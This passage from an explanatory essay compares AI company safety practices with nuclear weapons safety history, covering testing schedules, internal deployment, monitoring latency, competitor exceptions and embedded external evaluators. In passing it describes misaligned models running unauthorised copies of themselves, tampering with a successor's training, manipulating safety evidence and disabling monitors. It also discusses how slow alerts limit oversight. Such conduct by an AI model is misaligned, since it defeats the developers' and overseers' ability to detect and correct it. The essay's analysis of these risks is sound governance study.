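The company's explanation is reasonable for some tests. If a model does something harmful once in 10,000 attempts, testers need about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Computers that run 10,000 tests a day can finish in three days. But automation helps much less when a specialist has to invent a new kind of attack, or when a biologist has to judge whether an answer would help someone make a weapon.

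Testers also need time to act on what they find. If a test takes five days, a repair ten and a second test another five, a company with a week left can find a fault but cannot fix it without missing its launch date. It can instead block the affected feature or release the model with the fault. Even if the tests are good, a short testing period therefore makes safety depend more on whether the company is willing to delay the launch.

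Critics also complained that testers sometimes examined an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from one stage of training, instead of the version that customers would use. Further training could add dangerous abilities or weaken safeguards. OpenAI replied in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that outside assessors had received both early checkpoints of o3 and the final launch candidates. This answers the complaint about versions but leaves the one about time unanswered.

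Testing the final version, by contrast, comes too late to influence most of development. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether AI models deceive their developers, wrote in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently outsiders had often tested only the last checkpoint, shortly before release. It argued that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

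The clearest evidence of extra time in 2026 is OpenAI's two-week pause and the longer outside reviews that began in November. One review lasts six weeks and another four months. The reviews cover training methods and internal use as well as finished models, so their length is not directly comparable with the few days some testers had for o3.

Frequent deadlines can also make tests shallower. In 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six, after finding that the shorter interval led teams to test often instead of thoroughly. Its current policy requires a risk report on its models every three to six months, separate from the release schedule. A much more capable model still needs its own published analysis when it goes on sale.

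### Use inside the company

A model can affect the world before any customer sees it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expected the most advanced systems to appear inside companies first, and thought some might never be released. If AI can do the work of AI researchers, who are scarce and expensive, the leading company can use its best model to get further ahead, which gives it less reason to share that model.

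NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Anthropic's use of AI to speed up model development had raised concerns in the field. Researchers wondered how close the leading companies were to having AI build more powerful models by itself.

AI can be useful even if it needs help. Suppose an agent completes half of its research tasks. If a project required three tasks in a row, and success at each were independent, the agent would finish it unaided only one time in eight. It could still save researchers time if its mistakes were easy to spot.

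When a new model would speed up a company's research, delaying its internal use holds that research back. Suppose the model would let researchers do 25% more work. If the company withheld it from them for four weeks of testing, it would lose about a week's worth of research. Withholding it only from the public for those four weeks would reduce sales but not slow research. The pressure to start internal use early can therefore be stronger than the pressure to release, and outsiders are less likely to notice if the company gives in.

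Apollo Research gives two examples of what could go wrong if a model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. The model might run copies of itself inside the company without permission, or tamper with the training of its successor. A test just before public release would come too late to prevent either.

Internal use can also weaken safety tests. If a model helps write the next model's tests and analyse the results, one hidden fault could affect both the new model and the evidence that it is safe. More AI reviewers would help little if they shared that fault. Anthropic recommends that, once AI does much of the risk analysis, companies consider whether an AI system has manipulated the evidence.

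The main protection at this stage is monitoring. In OpenAI's system, simple detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each word or part of a word, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

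Pausing when in doubt is sensible because a mistaken pause wastes only time and money. But an agent acting every ten seconds could take 360 actions in an hour. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) lists the 30-minute delay among the points where published safeguards may be too slow. In October 2026, OpenAI said it now monitors every reinforcement learning run of its most capable models.

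Someone also needs clear authority to stop a model. Carlucci and colleagues used public documents to reconstruct how a typical leading AI company controls the coding agents it uses internally. They found a named authority that could expand an agent's use, but none that could reduce it or pause or restrict the agent. They stress that companies may have such people without naming them. OpenAI's August account provides some of this information, stating that the safety, security and research teams receive the alerts and should pause the activity.

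Public reporting can also lag behind internal use. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than its earlier models. Employees may therefore have used the model for weeks before the public learns about those risks. This is still better than not reporting them, and the policy also requires the company to explain later how it decided to start using the model.

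### If a competitor goes ahead

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The commitment applied regardless of what rivals did, but the company dropped it in February 2026. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

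Anthropic's current policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one careful company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

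Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, but only for models that could automate AI research or greatly speed it up. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that its own is safe. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards, it will wait until it can match those safeguards.

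Neither promise covers a close race with a careless competitor, when Anthropic would lose the most by pausing. Both also require good evidence about what rivals are doing in secret. Anthropic will often lack that evidence and so be free to continue. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, must approve the risk report if a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

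OpenAI's framework includes an explicit exception under which the company "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards would also have to remain more protective than the competitor's. Fortune (2025) reported that this exception drew criticism. OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as its foundation in May, but in August the company said it would revise the framework.

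Google DeepMind made a similar reservation in its *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025, which said that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. A later version of the framework set conditions for halting work, like OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's old policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared 12 companies' policies and found that nine included conditions for halting deployment, eight included conditions for halting development, and only six included both.

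| Text | When a safeguard or pause may give way | What limits the exception |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon directive, 1984 | It conflicts with operational requirements | The services must choose the safest design that meets the requirements |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Public notice, no meaningful rise in overall risk, and more protection than the competitor |
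| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other organisations do not adopt similar safeguards | The text sets no fixed test for this |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Anthropic is not clearly ahead, and at least one competitor lacks strong safeguards | Its own minimum plans, and approval by the board and the trust in some cases |

The Pentagon's rule let the armed services limit safety by writing demanding requirements. In the AI companies' texts, a competitor's behaviour can have the same effect. A military requirement stayed fixed until someone changed it, but any new release by a rival might now justify a weaker safeguard.

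OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the competitor might not prevent a gradual decline in safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 100 on some scale and a rival releases a model at 60. OpenAI could then drop to 61, and if another company went to 40, OpenAI could drop to 41. The condition on overall risk could prevent this decline, but only if companies apply it to the whole series of changes, because each step might look too small to matter.

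The argument from competition is strongest for misuse. If a criminal can already get the same help from a rival's unguarded model, blocking the request prevents little harm. The argument is much weaker for accidents inside a company. If each of five companies had an independent 1% chance a year of a catastrophic accident with its own models, the chance of at least one such accident would be about 5% a year. The fifth company would add its full share of that risk, however careless the other four were. Similarly, an unsafe Soviet warhead did not make an American one less likely to explode in a fire.

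Governments could remove some of the pressure by imposing the same rules on all developers, which Anthropic also recommends. But existing laws partly rely on rules that the companies write themselves. A California law, for example, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. A company that used a competitor exception in its framework could therefore argue that it was still complying with it.

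### Promised computing power

Safety researchers need powerful computers for their experiments and compete for them with teams building new models. In July 2023, OpenAI promised that over four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people.

The team lasted less than a year. Jan Leike, who helped lead it, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Kahn, 2024) cited people familiar with the work and reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never delivered the promised share.

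The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it applied only to the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If that was 100 units, the team would receive 20 over four years. If the company had 1,000 units by the end of that period, those 20 would be only 2% of the total.

In an August 2026 account, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it monitors. This extra computing power is for the ongoing protection of current models, whereas the 20% pledged in 2023 was for research on future ones. If the monitored work used a tenth of the company's computing power, monitoring would take about 2% of the total.

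A promise of a fixed share of computing power is better than a vague promise because people inside the company can check whether the share arrived. But it can still be used for the wrong work. Anthropic has instead set public goals for its safety research and promised to report whether it meets them, though it says these "are not hard commitments". It also makes a designated official responsible for ensuring that its safety policy has enough resources. Its goals may be closer to the results people want, but they are harder to compare with what the company spends on building models.

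### Outside evaluators

Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, much as examiners do at banks. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access". *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Altman's promise as a response to Anthropic's.

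In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations that test AI models or study how they work.

| Evaluator | What it examines at OpenAI | Access or output |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people inside the company for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Harmful or unintended behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Checkpoints, training records and monitoring records from that run |
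| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception | Staff on site for six weeks |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

These details come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the terms that Mowshowitz reproduces.

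Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask the evaluator to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It cannot publish information learned from talking to an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

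The right to report a refusal is valuable because it lets readers know that something is missing. If Apollo could publish only what OpenAI confirmed, readers might mistake a gap in the report for a clean result. Even with this right, they would have to take Apollo's word for how serious the missing information was.

OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. Its principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before a report appears, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could use, but it is harder to justify for a finding that the company tests its models badly, since publishing that would give an attacker little help.

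Critics thought the arrangement fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group, pointed out to NPR that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could discourage someone who wants to report a problem quietly.

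OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for such work yet and that evaluators can ask to speak to more people. OpenAI also said it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to start it, but agreed that it did not meet the promise.

The red teams that the Drell panel proposed would have been independent of a weapon's developers, much as AI evaluators are independent of AI companies. The red teams could also have appealed to the Nuclear Weapons Council and two cabinet secretaries, whereas AI evaluators have no comparable authority above the companies to appeal to. The evaluators' main power is to publish their findings, which the red teams could rarely have done because so much of their work would have been secret.

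Publication can put pressure on a company, but only after the evaluators have finished and the company has reviewed the text. By then the company may have released the model. Appealing to someone who can postpone the release would work faster. The panel also wanted those who wished to deploy a weapon to prove it was safe, whereas these AI evaluators have to find the problems themselves, in the parts of the company they can see.

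Evaluators may also hesitate to criticise a company that can end their access. Anthropic recognises this risk in its plans for separate reviews of its risk reports. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and their success should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar firms. They must not disclose confidential details but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. A full review is compulsory only if the trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model that can automate or greatly speed up AI research and the company has removed important information from the public version.

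### How far the nuclear comparison holds

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. These works cover the early development of the two technologies, international rivalry, treaties and institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Critics of the comparison object that nuclear weapons are a narrow kind of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where it fails, because we learn something by finding out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

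Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, think the differences matter more than the similarities. They still see value in sharing safety technology with rivals, as the United States shared ideas about coded locks with the Soviet Union. They quote Jason Matheny, a former White House official, who wanted to find "the permissive action link for AI". According to one study in Hatz's review, sharing complex safety technology requires a high degree of trust, because each side may reveal sensitive information.

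The comparison works well for the question of who judges the risk. The service that wanted a weapon chaired the groups that reviewed its safety, and AI companies likewise make the final decision about their own models. Laws and outside evaluators now somewhat limit the companies' control, as the Atomic Energy Commission's lone vote once limited the military's control over safety reviews.

Competition has a similar effect. Faster and more accurate Soviet missiles gave the United States a reason to keep its weapons ready, and a competitor's next model gives an AI company a reason to finish sooner. Hatz describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which races between closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. In that model, investing in safety can even increase the risk by encouraging companies to deploy immature systems sooner. In 1961, Sandia's engineers similarly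 suggested that safer weapons might make a higher state of alert acceptable.

Ord, whose work Hatz also reviews, uses the history of the bomb to argue against leaving safety work until the end. Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project despite its strict security. He concludes that a leading AI project could not count on secrecy to keep rivals far behind, so it would have very little time for safety research once powerful AI was close. His argument strengthens the case for building safeguards in from the start, as designers eventually did with warheads.

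A clean record can mislead people in both fields. Officials thought nuclear weapons were safe partly because none had ever detonated by accident. AI has not yet caused mass deaths, as Klyman and Piliero note, but this is even weaker evidence of safety. If 20 advanced models had each completed its period of use without a catastrophe, the record would rule out only a constant risk above about 14% per model, at 95% confidence. The next model would also have new abilities, so the old record might not apply to it.

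Tests that compare each model with the previous one can have the same weakness. In Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, the assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic deception than in the comparison models. This helps in judging the change from one model to the next. But if each model were 20% riskier than the last and no one called the increase substantial, the risk would be about six times as high after ten generations.

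AI companies can find common failures quickly because their systems are in constant use. A fault that appears once in a million requests would show up about 100 times a day in a service with 100 million daily requests, whereas the United States had 32 recorded nuclear weapon accidents to learn from. But a model that behaved badly only in rare and important situations could still escape notice.

AI companies can also repair models faster. A company can update a filter for every customer within hours, while fitting ENDS to existing bombs took years after officials had agreed to it. OpenAI paused training within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, but the SRAM-A missile stayed on alert for 16 years after the first warnings. However, each new version needs new tests. Updates also do not reach copies outside the company's control, and nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it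 for anyone to download.

Revenue strengthens the "always" side of the dilemma in ordinary times. A warhead deters attacks while in storage, so a week's delay in modifying it loses no sales, but an AI company loses income every week it holds back a finished model. Customers can counter this pressure by leaving a company whose models cause harm, but only if they learn about the harm and can trace it to the company. They may never hear of a risk taken during internal use.

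The greatest technical difference is that AI models have no known equivalent of a warhead's weak links, the essential parts that fail in a fire before the safety barriers do. Klyman and Piliero point out that people can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, or training it further, on dangerous material. The safeguards then fail first and the dangerous abilities remain, the reverse of what happens in a well-designed warhead.

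A company can come closer to a weak link on its own computers. For example, it could make a model stop running whenever the monitoring system fails, so that an agent could not gain freedom by disabling its monitor. But a thief could copy the model to another computer and run it without that safeguard. To work like a weak link, the protection would have to be part of what makes the model capable, so that removing it also destroyed the dangerous abilities.
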